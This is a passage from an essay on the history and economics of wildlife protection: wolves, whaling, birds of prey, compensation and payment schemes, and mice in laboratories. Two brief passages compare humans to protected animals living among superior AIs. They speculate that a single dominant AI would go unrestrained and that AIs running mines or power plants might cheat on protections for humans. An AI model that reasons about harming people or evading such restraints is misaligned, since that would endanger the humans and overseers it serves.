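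Nobody had to release wolves in Europe. They had disappeared from Britain, Germany and France but survived in the east, in Spain and in Italy. Italy had about 100 when it stopped paying bounties for them in 1971. Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca, in *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union*, trace the later legal protection to the Bern Convention of 1979, an international treaty on wildlife, and the EU's Habitats Directive of 1992. Meanwhile, farmers were abandoning poor upland pastures. Forest grew back, and deer and wild boar multiplied.

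Italian wolves crossed into France in 1992, and Polish wolves raised pups on an army training ground in Saxony in 2000. Ilka Reinhardt and colleagues found in 2019 that wolves returning to Germany tended to settle on military land first, and survived better there than in nature reserves. The army kept most other people out, though it did nothing special for wolves. Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues counted at least 21,500 wolves across Europe in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier.

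### Why substitutes did not save whales at first

Nineteenth-century whalers sold whale oil for lamps. Kerosene, a cheaper lamp fuel made from petroleum, came into wide use in the 1860s, but most of the killing came after that, contrary to the popular story that kerosene saved the whales. Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko (2014) added up the catches of industrial whaling and found that almost 2.9 million whales were killed between 1900 and 1999, about two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere.

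Kerosene replaced whale oil for lighting, but in the early 1900s manufacturers learned to harden the oil into a solid fat for soap and margarine. Explosive harpoons and steam-powered boats let whalers catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for rowing boats, and factory ships let them process whales at sea. In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed more than 29,000 blue whales around Antarctica.

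Whaling countries set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946, partly to prevent overhunting from ruining the industry. For years it set a single shared quota for the Antarctic, measured in "blue whale units". One unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Every fleet raced to catch as much as possible before the quota ran out, since any whale a captain spared was usually left for a competitor.

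The units also kept scarcity from slowing the killing of blue whales. Whalers did not have to search for the last ones, because fin whales paid for the voyage and any blue whale they met on the way added to the profit. Trevor Branch and colleagues (2004) estimate that Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to about 360 in 1973. The commission did not fully protect them until the mid-1960s.

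Even a single owner of all the whales might have done the same. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that it can pay to wipe out a slow-breeding animal. Suppose a company owns 10,000 whales, each worth $1,000 after the cost of catching it, and the population can grow by 4% a year.

| Choice | Money now | Income each year |
|---|---|---|
| Kill only the yearly growth (400 whales) | $0 | $400,000 |
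| Kill all 10,000 and invest the money at 7% | $10 million | $700,000 |

If the last whale costs about the same to catch as the first, a whaling company earns more by killing every whale and banking the money, because savings grow faster than whale populations. In such cases, long-term self-interest protects only animals that multiply faster than the interest rate.

Soviet whaling had less to do with profit. Ivashchenko and Clapham worked out from secret records that Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. The state rewarded crews for meeting catch targets set by weight, and crews sometimes threw away much of the animal. The fleets could therefore kill huge numbers of whales even when hardly anyone wanted the products.

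### The whaling moratorium

Palm and soybean oil became cheap enough to replace whale oil in margarine, and the big whales became hard to find. One country after another stopped whaling. Britain sent its last fleet to the Antarctic in 1962, the Netherlands quit in 1964, the United States closed its last whaling station in 1971, and Australia closed its own in 1978.

For one whale product, protection came before the substitute and probably sped up its development. American carmakers used sperm whale oil in automatic transmissions. In 1970 the government listed the sperm whale as endangered, which stopped imports of the oil, and chemists then developed replacements.

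Public sympathy for whales grew mostly after the whaling industry had begun to shrink. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released a record of humpback songs, which sold more than 100,000 copies. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and in 1975 Greenpeace activists began putting their boats between Soviet harpoons and whales.

The Whaling Commission rejected a moratorium in 1972 by six votes to four. But any country can join the commission, and over the next decade many that had never owned a whaling fleet did, often encouraged by campaigners. On 23 July 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so it would have failed if two supporters had changed sides. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union, which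 all still had whalers, voted no.

The moratorium took effect from the 1985–86 season. Members can opt out of a decision by objecting in time. Norway did so, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Their quota has recently been over 1,000 minke whales a year, but they have killed only about 400 to 600, so weak demand seems to limit the hunt more than the quota does.

Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and then hunted under an exemption for research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters, although the Japanese eat about 2,000 tonnes of whale meat a year, down from more than 200,000 in 1962. Iceland still issues licences, but its whalers have skipped several recent seasons. Separate rules allow some Indigenous and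 local communities, for example in Alaska and Greenland, to kill whales for food.

Some whale populations have recovered well. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s but had reached about 25,000 by 2019. Antarctic blue whales, however, probably still number only a few thousand.

### Birds of prey

Americans had good evidence almost from the start that killing hawks was a mistake. In 1885 Pennsylvania offered 50 cents for every dead hawk, owl, weasel or mink, because they ate chickens. C. Hart Merriam, a zoologist at the Department of Agriculture, checked the accounts a year and a half later. The state had spent about $90,000 on bounties for at least 128,571 animals, most of them hawks and owls. Merriam valued the chickens these animals would have eaten at $1,875.

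The birds would also have eaten a great many mice. Merriam assumed that each bird prevented $20 of damage a year by doing so, which comes to

128,571 × $20 × 1.5 years ≈ $3.86 million.

By this reckoning, Pennsylvania lost about $2,100 for every dollar of poultry it saved. The figure is far too high, because it counts every animal as a hawk or owl and assumes that neither other predators nor a lack of food would have limited the extra mice. Even without counting the mice, the state had spent $48 for each dollar of poultry saved. It repealed the law in 1887. In 1893 Merriam's colleague A. K. Fisher published the contents of about 2,700 hawk and owl stomachs and concluded that most species helped farmers.

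This did not end the killing. Hunters blamed hawks for taking game birds, and many enjoyed shooting them. Pennsylvania put a $5 bounty on goshawks in 1929. Every autumn, migrating hawks pass low over a ridge in the east of the state, and men shot them there by the hundred. In 1932 Richard Pough, a young conservationist, photographed rows of the dead birds.

Rosalie Edge, a New York suffragist who had founded a conservation group in 1929, saw the pictures and found that the established bird societies had done nothing. In 1934 she leased about 1,400 acres of the ridge and hired a warden to turn the shooters away. The killing there stopped that season, long before any law required it. The place, Hawk Mountain, became the world's first refuge for birds of prey.

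Congress protected the bald eagle in 1940. In the law's opening words, it called the bird a symbol of "the American ideals of freedom" and warned that it was in danger of extinction. But the law did not cover Alaska, where salmon fishers and fox farmers saw eagles as competitors, and where the territory paid bounties on about 128,000 eagles between 1917 and the early 1950s. Congress added golden eagles in 1962, with an exception for ranchers who were losing livestock. Most hawks and owls had no federal protection until 1972. Birds that annoyed an organised group tended to get protection later or with exceptions.

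By then the main danger to eagles was accidental harm by people. After 1945 farmers sprayed large quantities of the insecticide DDT, which built up in fish and small birds and then in the birds of prey that ate them. The birds of prey laid eggs with thinner shells, which broke in the nest. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared peregrine falcon eggs in old and new collections and found that the shells had become about a fifth thinner or lighter since the late 1940s.

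The warden at Hawk Mountain had counted passing birds since 1934, and Rachel Carson used his figures in *Silent Spring* (1962). Young birds made up 40% of the bald eagles he counted in the late 1930s but only 20% in the late 1950s. Sympathy for hawks had led to counts that helped reveal a danger nobody knew about in 1934.

In 1963 the lower 48 states had just over 400 known pairs of bald eagles. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT in 1972. American use had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to around 12 million, because insects had become resistant and farmers had newer chemicals. The government took the bald eagle off the endangered list in 2007 and later estimated that the lower 48 had 316,700 of the birds.

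### What came first

The table gives rough dates for five possible causes of protection.

| | Wolves in the US | Large whales | Eagles and hawks in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe scarcity | By the 1930s | By the early 1960s for blue whales | 1950s and 1960s |
| Substitute | Not needed | Vegetable oils, by the 1960s | Newer insecticides, 1960s |
| Fewer people bearing the cost | 1920s to 1970s | 1960s and 1970s | 1940s to 1960s |
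| New ecological knowledge | 1940s | Early 1960s | 1880s |
| Organised sympathy | 1960s and 1970s | 1970s | From 1929 |
| Main legal protection | 1973 | 1982 | 1940 and 1972 |

The first cause of change varied. It was scarcity for wolves and whales and knowledge for hawks, though that knowledge had little effect for fifty years. Organised sympathy for wolves and whales came shortly before the law changed. It came earlier for birds of prey, with Edge campaigning by 1929, eleven years before the bald eagle law and more than forty before most hawks and owls had federal protection. These dates fit the idea that campaigns are needed to pass laws but succeed only after other changes have weakened the opposition. But the dates for wolves and whales would also fit if campaigners had merely taken credit for a change that was already coming.

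From the 1940s, American farmers moved their chickens into large sheds where hawks could not reach them. This was lucky for hawks, because it probably removed the oldest reason for shooting birds of prey, but the same industrial methods made life worse for hens.

Much of the evidence fits the cynical view that people protect an animal only once it is no longer worth killing. The blue whale got full protection when whalers could hardly find one, Congress protected wolves when ranchers had none left to shoot, and DDT was losing its value before the ban.

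Egrets are the clearest exception, because they gained protection while killing them was still profitable. In the 1890s hatmakers bought their white breeding plumes, and by 1903 hunters could get about $32 an ounce, more than the price of gold. Two Boston women, Harriet Hemenway and Minna Hall, started a boycott of feathered hats in 1896 that grew into a national network of Audubon societies. Several states banned the killing, Congress restricted trade in illegally killed birds in 1900, and New York, the centre of the hat trade, banned the sale of the plumes in 1910. Plume hunters murdered wardens who got in their way, including Guy Bradley in Florida in 1905.

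Minke whales are another exception. The moratorium covered them too, although they were still numerous in 1982 and several countries were hunting them for meat. The cynic's rule also fails in the other direction. The Pennsylvania hawks were never worth killing, yet people kept shooting them for half a century.

A better rule is that animals gain protection when the people who would lose by it are too few or too weak to prevent it. The plume trade employed some hunters and milliners, but millions of people could give up feathers without real hardship. Most of the countries that voted to end whaling had no whalers, and most Coloradans who voted to reintroduce wolves had no cattle. The rule also explains why eagles in Alaska were protected later than those elsewhere in the United States.

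In all these cases, one group of humans restrained another. Humans living beside many superior AIs might benefit in the same way if most of those AIs had nothing to gain from harming people and could stop the ones that did. If a single AI were dominant, there would be no other AIs able to restrain it. Timing would also matter. The Antarctic blue whale counts as saved even though its population fell from 239,000 to 360, and few people would accept a similar outcome for humans.

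### The EU makes wolves easier to kill

Of the three, only wolves brought back the original problem when they recovered. More wolves kill more sheep, and European governments have been reducing protection for wolves since 2024.

The member states of the Bern Convention voted in December 2024 to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected", and the European Commission proposed the same change to EU law in March 2025, according to *European Parliament Confirms Greater Flexibility in Wolf Management Across Europe* by FACE, the European hunters' federation. The European Parliament's *Habitats Directive* records that the Parliament agreed by 371 votes to 162, with 37 abstentions. The change took effect on 14 July 2025, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/1237* gives EU member states until 15 January 2027 to adapt their laws. They can now allow ordinary hunting if wolf numbers stay healthy,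 or keep the stricter rules.

Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca criticise the decision as the result of a rushed consultation and contrary to the evidence. Critics have also noted that a wolf killed a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, in September 2022, a year before the Commission began its review. The pony's death may have contributed to the decision, but pressure for the change began much earlier. FACE's *Large Carnivore Updates* (2025) describes more than ten years of requests from governments, regions and members of the European Parliament, and 19 months of lobbying by the federation itself.

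National governments have moved quickly. Lower Austria made the wolf a huntable predator from 3 February 2026, according to NÖ Jagdverband's *Zusammenfassung der Änderungen des NÖ Jagdgesetzes und der NÖ Jagdverordnung*, a summary by the province's hunting association. In Germany the wolf moved from conservation law into hunting law on 2 April 2026. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundesjagdgesetzes und zur Änderung des Bundesnaturschutzgesetzes* (2026) sets out how the system works:

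- Where the wolf population is in good condition, the state draws up a management plan and hunters may shoot wolves from 1 July to 31 October. Legal challenges do not suspend the plan.
- Where it is in poor condition, hunters generally need a permit, which they can get to prevent economic damage or protect public safety.
- If an official assessor finds that a wolf has killed livestock despite reasonable protection such as fencing, hunters need no permit. For up to six weeks they may hunt within 20 kilometres, until someone has shot a wolf. This also applies outside the hunting season, and where a state has no plan yet.

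A circle with a radius of 20 kilometres covers about 1,260 square kilometres, enough room for several packs. The hunt ends as soon as someone shoots any wolf in the circle, even if it was not the one that attacked. The hunt therefore works more like a cull of one local wolf per attack than like a punishment.

Germany told the Commission in 2025 that its wolf population was in good condition. An article in a wolf-protection society's newsletter, *Rudelnachrichten* (2026), calls that assessment political rather than scientific. Deutscher Bauernverband's *Bundestag schafft Möglichkeit zur effizienten Regulierung des Wolfes* (2026), a statement the farmers' union issued on the day of the vote in March, described the population as still growing unchecked. Official monitoring for 2025/26, however, found that it was barely growing, with 288 territories and at least 1,682 wolves. *Wolf monitoring*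 (2026), from the anti-hunting campaign Wild beim Wild, adds that people had killed nine wolves illegally and that most of the wolves found dead had died on roads.

The growth of Germany's wolf population had slowed before most of the new hunting could have had an effect. In Tierwelt's *Wolfsbestand stagniert* (2026), an environmental ethnologist says the German dispute is less about ecology than about culture. The states have gone ahead with hunting measures anyway. ntv's *Wölfe in Sachsen können künftig bejagt werden* (2026) reported in September that Saxony, where wolves first returned, had handed responsibility for them to its hunting authorities. Brandenburg's management plan took effect on 19 November and provides for yearly quotas, according to Wolfsschutz Deutschland's *Brandenburg nimmt den Wolf ins Jagdrecht* (2026).

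Bavaria had wanted to go further, but Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bundesjagdgesetz bestimmt aktuell über Wolf* (2026) complained that the federal law had blocked the state from setting its own maximum number of wolves to shoot. By October, Bavarian authorities had nevertheless issued 14 permits to shoot wolves, mostly without announcing them, according to Wolfsschutz Deutschland's *Heimliches Todesurteil per Gesetz* (2026).

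These disputes often involve very few animals. In Hesse, the argument was about two young wolves near Greifenstein. Proplanta's *Jagdzeit 2026 endet* (2026) reported that when the hunting season ended, hunters complained of hostility and livestock owners complained of pressure from interest groups.

### The American dispute over wolves

Wolves in the United States have lost and regained legal protection several times. In 2011 Congress removed it in Montana, Idaho and parts of three neighbouring states. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed it in most of the rest of the country. Wisconsin held a hunt in February 2021, and licensed hunters killed 218 wolves in less than three days, although their limit was 119. The Biden administration defended the 2020 removal, but a federal court overturned it in 2022.

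In December 2025, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to remove protection from gray wolves again. According to the Wolf Conservation Center's *Protect gray wolves!*, the bill would make the government reissue the 2020 decision within 60 days and bar courts from reviewing it. The margin was much narrower than the 355 to 4 vote of 1973, although that vote was about endangered species in general rather than an animal that eats cattle.

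On 4 August 2026 Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He said that farmers in Wisconsin were "bearing the burden" of the wolf's protection. Cory Booker of New Jersey, a state with no wolves, objected (Stevenson, 2026, *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf*). The bill was still pending in committee three weeks later (Dorenkamp, 2026, *Bill to delist gray wolf sits in Senate committee*).

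Opponents of protection then turned to the administration. On 21 August, industry groups and nonprofits asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to delist the wolf (Cheuk, 2026, *Property rights group petitions FWS to strip protections for gray wolves*). Two weeks later, President Trump signed an order giving Interior Secretary Doug Burgum 90 days to decide whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves had met the criteria for recovery. If they have, Burgum must begin to delist or downgrade them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order also makes it easier to get permission to kill wolves and directs officials to encourage states to drop their own protections.

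Ranchers had recently been angry with Trump for allowing more imports of cheap beef, and the Sierra Club, a conservation group, told AFP that the order was meant to placate them. Opponents also argue that wolves have not fully recovered, according to Corbin (2026), in *Trump gives feds 90 days to consider removing endangered species protections*. The deadline was around 3 December. Burgum had not announced a decision by 20 November, according to George-Griffin (2026), in *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*.

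The Mexican wolf, a smaller subspecies in the Southwest, suggests that being rare may not be enough to keep an animal protected. It numbered only 317 at the end of 2025. A House committee still advanced a bill in January to end its federal protection, according to RFD-TV's *NCBA* (2026), which carries a statement from the cattle industry.

Whales have kept their protection more securely, for two reasons. Recovering humpback populations don't kill livestock, so few people have a new reason to want whales dead. Lifting the moratorium also takes a three-quarters majority, as passing it did, so a minority can now block any return to commercial whaling. Japan's 2018 proposal to resume it lost by 41 votes to 27, and would have failed even with those numbers reversed.

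## Who pays for living with wild animals

Wolves are hard to protect partly because most of the people who want them back don't lose sheep to them. Elephants and lions raise the same problem. An elephant lover in Berlin loses nothing to elephants, while a farmer beside an African national park can lose a season's maize to them in one night. In India, elephants kill more than 500 people a year.

In April 2024 Botswana's president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, threatened to send 20,000 elephants to Germany, where officials were considering stricter limits on importing hunting trophies. He said Germans should try living with the animals the way they were telling Botswana to.

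### What the animals cost

The same loss hurts a poor family far more than a rich one. *The unequal burden of human-wildlife conflict* (Braczkowski, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2023) compares the price of one 250 kg calf with the average yearly income per person in 133 countries where large carnivores live near cattle. On average, the calf was worth 32% of a year's income in developing economies and 4% in developed ones. In eight countries, including Mozambique, Malawi and Laos, it was worth more than the average yearly income.

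Cattle prices were similar in rich and poor countries, so the eightfold gap mostly reflects differences in income. The calculation leaves out how often carnivores attack, so it shows how badly one attack would hurt, not how much people lose overall. Braczkowski and colleagues cite local studies of actual losses. Families living in a national park in Bhutan lost 17% of their yearly income per person to tigers and leopards, and families at the edge of the Serengeti in Tanzania lost over 19% to leopards and lions.

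Crop raiding, in which wild animals eat or trample crops, is just as uneven. In a study published in 1998, the geographer Lisa Naughton-Treves monitored fields beside Kibale National Park in Uganda for two years. Farmers lost an average of 4–7% of their crops each season, but some lost a whole field of maize or cassava. Elephants came rarely and only to a few places, but the damage could be catastrophic. Neighbours' livestock also did a lot of damage, but farmers seldom complained about it because livestock, unlike elephants, had owners, who were expected by local custom to compensate the farmer.

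In a 2021 study in southern Africa, Jonathan Salerno and colleagues found that wildlife, mainly elephants, had damaged crops at 58% of the households sampled over one year. The affected households were more likely to go short of food.

European livestock losses to wolves are small in total. Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimate that the European Union's roughly 19,000 wolves kill about 56,000 domestic animals a year, or about three per wolf and 0.02% of the EU's livestock. A Council of Europe presentation gives a figure of 65,500 for 2022. European governments pay about €17 million a year in compensation, less than four cents per EU resident.

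Livestock losses to wolves fall on a few farms. Denmark had fewer than 100 wolves in 2022. In 2025, wolves there killed 1,239 sheep and 32 cattle in 239 attacks, or about five animals per attack, according to B.T.'s *Over 1200 husdyr blev dræbt i ulveangreb sidste år* (2026). Damage tends to rise when wolves reach a new area and fall as farmers put up electric fences or get guard dogs. In Flanders, it fell from 189 animals in 2021 to 99 in 2024, according to Green European Journal's *How Politics Is Killing Europe's Wolves*.

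### Compensation after a loss

Most European governments pay farmers after a carnivore kills their livestock. *Conflict Misleads Large Carnivore Management and Conservation* describes how rangers in Asturias, in northern Spain, first check the damage in the field. The checking and waiting can make the payment worth much less than the animal.

Suppose lions kill one of a herder's cows each year, and a cow is worth $400. Making a claim costs the herder $20 in travel and lost work. Rangers can confirm only half the kills, because scavengers leave little to inspect. The money arrives a year late, and the herder has to borrow at 25% in the meantime. If the government pays *P* for each confirmed kill, a dead cow brings in on average

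0.5 × *P* / 1.25 − $20.

When *P* is $400, which the government would call full compensation, this comes to $140. The herder still loses $260 a year.

Whether the herder tolerates the lions also depends on what it would cost to get rid of them. Say that killing them costs $100 a year, counting the time, the danger and the risk of a fine. Tolerating them is worthwhile if the herder's remaining loss is no more than that:

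$400 + $20 − 0.5 × *P* / 1.25 ≤ $100, so *P* ≥ $800.

The government therefore has to pay twice what the cow is worth. The table shows how much of this is due to poor verification and delay.

| Kills that rangers confirm | Delay | Payment needed per confirmed kill |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | $320 |
| All | One year | $400 |
| Half | None | $640 |
| Half | One year | $800 |

Prompt payment for every kill would also be cheaper for the government, at $320 per dead cow instead of an average of $400, provided the extra checking cost less than $80. Simply raising the payment to $800 would also give some herders a reason to let lions kill their cattle, because a herder who could be sure of getting a kill confirmed would receive the equivalent of $620 today for a $400 cow.

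The example also leaves out fear. Braczkowski and colleagues cite research from Zimbabwe that put the cost of a lion's presence at $180 per person per year, because people feared it and did not trust the authorities to compensate them.

### How compensation can backfire

The economists Bulte and Rondeau (2005) argue in *Why Compensating Wildlife Damages May Be Bad for Conservation* that compensation can harm the animals it is meant to protect. A farmer who expects payment for a dead cow has less reason to build a fence or guard the herd at night. Economists call this moral hazard, and it also affects ordinary insurance.

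Better guarding would not remove the other problems they identify. Compensation makes farming more profitable where wild animals live, so it works like a farm subsidy. People may then spend less time hunting but clear more forest for crops. Some who would have left for the city may stay, and others may move in. Where no land is left to clear, herders may keep more cattle, which eat the grass that wild grazing animals need. Lions mainly eat those wild animals, so their numbers could fall even if nobody shoots them.

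Rondeau and Bulte later found, using a mathematical model in *Wildlife Damage and Agriculture* (2007), that compensation could even drive a species extinct and leave local people worse off. The real-world evidence they offered in 2005 is much thinner. Their main example is the Gir forest in India, the last refuge of the Asiatic lion, where insurance against lion attacks seems to have been followed by more grazing, less wild prey and more conflict.

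Bulte and Rondeau accept that compensation may work where farmers cannot expand. Their objection to it elsewhere also assumes fairly generous payments. A herder who gets back $140 for a $400 cow is unlikely to buy more cows as a result. So compensation too small to make people tolerate lions is probably also too small to cause much extra farming, though it could still lead herders to guard their animals a little less.

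Governments can limit moral hazard by paying only farmers who take precautions. One compensation scheme in Kenya's Maasai country required herders to enclose their livestock at night. After studying eight years of lion killings there, Leela Hazzah and colleagues estimated in 2014 that compensation had cut the number of lions killed by 87–91%. A programme that employed local people to track lions and warn herders cut the number by 99%, with or without compensation. Nobody assigned the programmes to areas at random, but such large drops are unlikely to be pure coincidence.

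Compensation does not necessarily make people more tolerant of predators. Naughton-Treves and colleagues surveyed more than 500 rural people in Wisconsin about wolves and published the results in 2003. People who had been compensated for a loss were no more tolerant of wolves than people who had reported a loss but received nothing. Both groups approved of compensation. A farmer can evidently take the money and still want the wolves gone, and the payment helps wolves only if it makes the farmer less likely to shoot them.

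### Insurance

In an insurance scheme, herders pay a regular premium into a fund that pays out when a predator kills an animal. If predators kill one cow in 20 each year and a cow is worth $400, the yearly premium has to be at least $20 per cow. This can help a family with three cows a lot, because it replaces an occasional disaster with a small yearly cost. But unless someone else adds money, the herders together still pay for every cow the predators kill, and people who live far away pay nothing.

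A project in Baltistan, in northern Pakistan, combined herders' premiums with income from trekking tourists to cover losses to snow leopards. Villagers checked one another's claims for fraud. They knew whose goats were missing, and a false claim would use up their own money. But a village fund is small and could run out, because a snow leopard that gets into a pen can kill many animals in one night, and every member may need a payout in the same bad winter.

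### Paying for live predators

A government can also pay people for having predators on their land, whether or not the predators kill livestock. In the lion example, a herder who received $300 a year for having lions around would have no reason to kill them and would not need to file a claim. The herder would still have reason to guard the cattle, because each cow saved would be worth the full $400.

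CERE's *Using incentive payments to promote human–carnivore coexistence* describes a pilot scheme in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Conservation Area that paid villages according to how many lions observers saw on their land each month. Over three years, the villages earned more than twice the value of the livestock that lions killed or injured, and they spent most of the money on education.

A village can gain overall from living with wild animals while one household loses heavily. Suppose 20 households share $800 a year equally for having lions nearby, and the lions eat one $400 cow a year. If they always take it from the herd nearest the park, that household loses $400 and receives only $40. It would gain by killing the lions, but its neighbours would lose a total of $760 in payments. The neighbours would do better to cover its losses than to lose the lions, but the payment scheme alone does not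 require them to.

Sweden has the oldest scheme of this kind. Wolverines in the north of the country live largely on reindeer, which belong to Sami herders and are very hard to guard because they graze over huge areas. Since 1996 the state has paid Sami villages, which are herding communities with their own grazing areas, for each wolverine litter that inspectors document there. The rate has been 200,000 kronor (roughly €18,000) for most of that time. Each village decides how much to share among its herders and how much to spend on common costs, according to the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU 2010).

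The best evidence that such payments reduce illegal killing comes from *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery* (Persson, Rauset and Chapron, 2015), which tracked 95 adult wolverines by radio transmitter between 1996 and 2011. Poachers killed about 8% of the females and 21% of the males each year. Only females produce the litters that bring in money, so we would expect this difference if the payments were protecting them.

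Females do not seem to be harder to kill than males. Persson and colleagues found that males and females each made up about half of the kills in Norway, where people can hunt wolverines legally. They also calculated that if Swedish poachers had killed females as often as males, the population would have shrunk by 3% a year instead of growing by 6%. Over ten years, it would have lost a quarter of its wolverines rather than growing by almost 80%.

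Recorded wolverine litters rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. Some of that increase could be due to herders searching harder for dens once a den was worth 200,000 kronor, but search effort does not affect the radio data. Finland, which has similar reindeer herding but pays for losses after they happen, had hardly any litters in its herding area.

It is less clear that the money itself protected the females, because Persson and colleagues could not separate the effect of the payments from the effect of having people around. Inspectors and herders look for dens between March and May, when the snow also makes poaching easiest, and poachers want to avoid meeting them. Before 1996 people often dug up dens to kill mothers with their cubs, but nobody reported an attempt in the years that followed.

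### How Sweden let the payments fall behind

*The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026) reports that the scheme has since run into trouble in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county. As wolverines multiply, they eat more reindeer, so a successful scheme costs more each year. But the government kept the payment per litter at its 2002 level for two decades, while inflation roughly halved its value.

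The Sami Parliament calculates that Swedish law requires paying reindeer herders at least 480,000 kronor per carnivore litter, according to the University of York's *One of the world's most famous wildlife coexistence schemes falls short* (2026). Even with the increase of 25,000 kronor that the government offered in 2024, herders get less than half that amount. Some now call themselves "carnivore breeders rather than meat producers", according to SLU's *Crisis for Sweden's celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026).

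Norrbotten's share of the country's recorded wolverine litters has fallen from two-thirds in the early 2000s to less than one-third. This exaggerates the decline, because wolverines have spread south, which would reduce Norrbotten's share even if none had disappeared there, and milder winters have made tracks harder to find. The researchers still think the county's population has fallen. They show that the decline came as the payments lost value and herders lost trust in the state, but not that herders are killing more wolverines.

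Sweden is switching to counting individual wolverines by their DNA, a method that depends less on snow. But if herders are paid as much for a male as for a breeding female, they will have less reason to protect females in particular.

### Income from tourism and hunting

Wild animals can also bring in money directly. Since 1996 Namibian law has let people who live on communal land form a conservancy, an association with rights to use and earn money from the wildlife there. Conservancies make deals with lodges and hunting companies. There are now 86, covering about a fifth of the country. Namibia's elephant population grew from roughly 7,500 in 1995 to about 24,000, but some of the elephants move back and forth across the border with Botswana, and the conservancies are only one of several possible causes of the increase.

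Robin Naidoo and colleagues examined the income of 77 conservancies between 1998 and 2013. Hunting typically began to pay within three years of a conservancy's founding, while tourism took about six. Hunting mainly supplied meat and the money to run the conservancy, and tourism mainly supplied jobs at lodges. When the researchers simulated a ban on trophy hunting, far fewer conservancies could cover their costs. Losing tourism reduced that number less, though many people would have lost their jobs.

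This explains much of the anger at foreign limits on hunting trophies. A German voter who opposes elephant hunting may reduce the income that makes Namibians willing to put up with elephants. The voter could reasonably reply that killing elephants for sport is wrong even if it pays for conservation, but would then need another way to cover the cost.

Conservancies have problems too. Lodge jobs for other people do not help a farmer whose maize an elephant ate, unless the conservancy passes on some of the income. Places without good scenery or roads attract few tourists. When the pandemic stopped international travel in 2020, tourism income collapsed, but elephants continued to eat crops.

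### When one group decides and another pays

People far from a predator seem to value it. In a survey by Ericsson, Kindberg and Bostedt, 47% of a representative sample of Swedes said they would pay for wolverine conservation, offering 1,253 kronor on average. Across roughly seven million adults, that would come to about 4 billion kronor. People promise more in surveys than they would pay, but even a hundredth of that sum would be more than double the 18 million kronor a year that herders were receiving for wolverines when Persson and colleagues wrote.

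The money to compensate the herders is therefore available, but nobody has to pay it. Swedes who like having wolverines in the country will have them whether or not the state pays the herders properly. Only about 2,500 people worked full time with reindeer when Zabel and Holm-Müller (2008) described the scheme, too few to matter much in an election.

Rural and urban Europeans largely agree about the recovery of large carnivores. Chapron, Epstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 10,807 people in 23 EU countries for *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth and hunting*. In every country, more people supported the recovery of wolves, bears and lynx than opposed it. Rural people were nearly as favourable as urban ones, and in Spain the gap was two percentage points. The survey did not look at farmers separately, though, and most rural people own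 no sheep, so the people who bear the costs are a small minority even in their own villages.

Most respondents also said they would not contact a politician about large carnivores, whichever side they were on. Chapron and colleagues warn that this can give organised groups a lot of influence. In March 2025, Spain's parliament used a late amendment to a food waste law to allow wolf hunting again, although most Spaniards with an opinion opposed hunting.

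Protection is unstable when one group decides on it and another bears the burden. The group that bears the burden can organise to change the law, as Europe's farmers and hunters have done with the wolf, or quietly break it. A parliament can protect every wolverine in Sweden, but a herder alone on a snowmobile decides whether a particular one lives. Humans are the stronger party but rarely act as one, so a protected animal can still be killed by anyone within reach who is unwilling to accept its protection.

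Superior AIs could be divided in a similar way. Most of them might want to keep the Earth fit for humans, while a few ran the mines and power plants that would have to close or move. Those few would bear the losses and be in the best position to cheat. The others could compensate them, and could perhaps check for cheating faster and more accurately than rangers can, but the payments would have to continue as the number of humans grew.

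## What happens when an animal's role changes

People often disagree about an elephant because it costs some of them money and earns money for others. They also treat animals of the same species differently depending on the role they give each one, such as food, companion, research subject or pest. These cases help to separate an animal's nature from the role people give it. Two mice in the same building can feel the same amount of pain, so a difference in how people treat them must have another cause.

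In 1988 the psychologist Harold Herzog described the mice in the Walters Life Sciences Building at the University of Tennessee. About 15,000 mice lived there in a typical year, nearly all of them research subjects, and a committee had to approve the experiments on them. The building also had a few pest mice, which could carry infections between rooms. Staff caught these with glue traps and didn't need the committee's approval, though Herzog doubted that the committee would ever have let a scientist glue a mouse to a piece of cardboard.

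Nearly all the pests were escaped research mice, so a mouse lost its protection when it got out of its cage. Staff had good reasons to catch it, since it was no longer any use to an experiment and might contaminate other experiments. Those reasons don't explain why staff could use a crueller method on it than on a caged mouse.

Laboratories have become more uneasy about this. Schoenberger, Prendergast and colleagues (2023), in *Preference of Escaped Mice for Live Capture or Glue Traps*, treat the trapping of escaped research mice in glue traps meant for insects as a welfare problem. A mouse's role can also change for the better. Herzog, in *Ethical Aspects of Relationships Between Humans and Research Animals*, reports that laboratory workers commonly make pets of some of their research animals. Herzog's family buried a pet mouse under a headstone while setting snap traps for the mice in the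 kitchen.

### Rabbits

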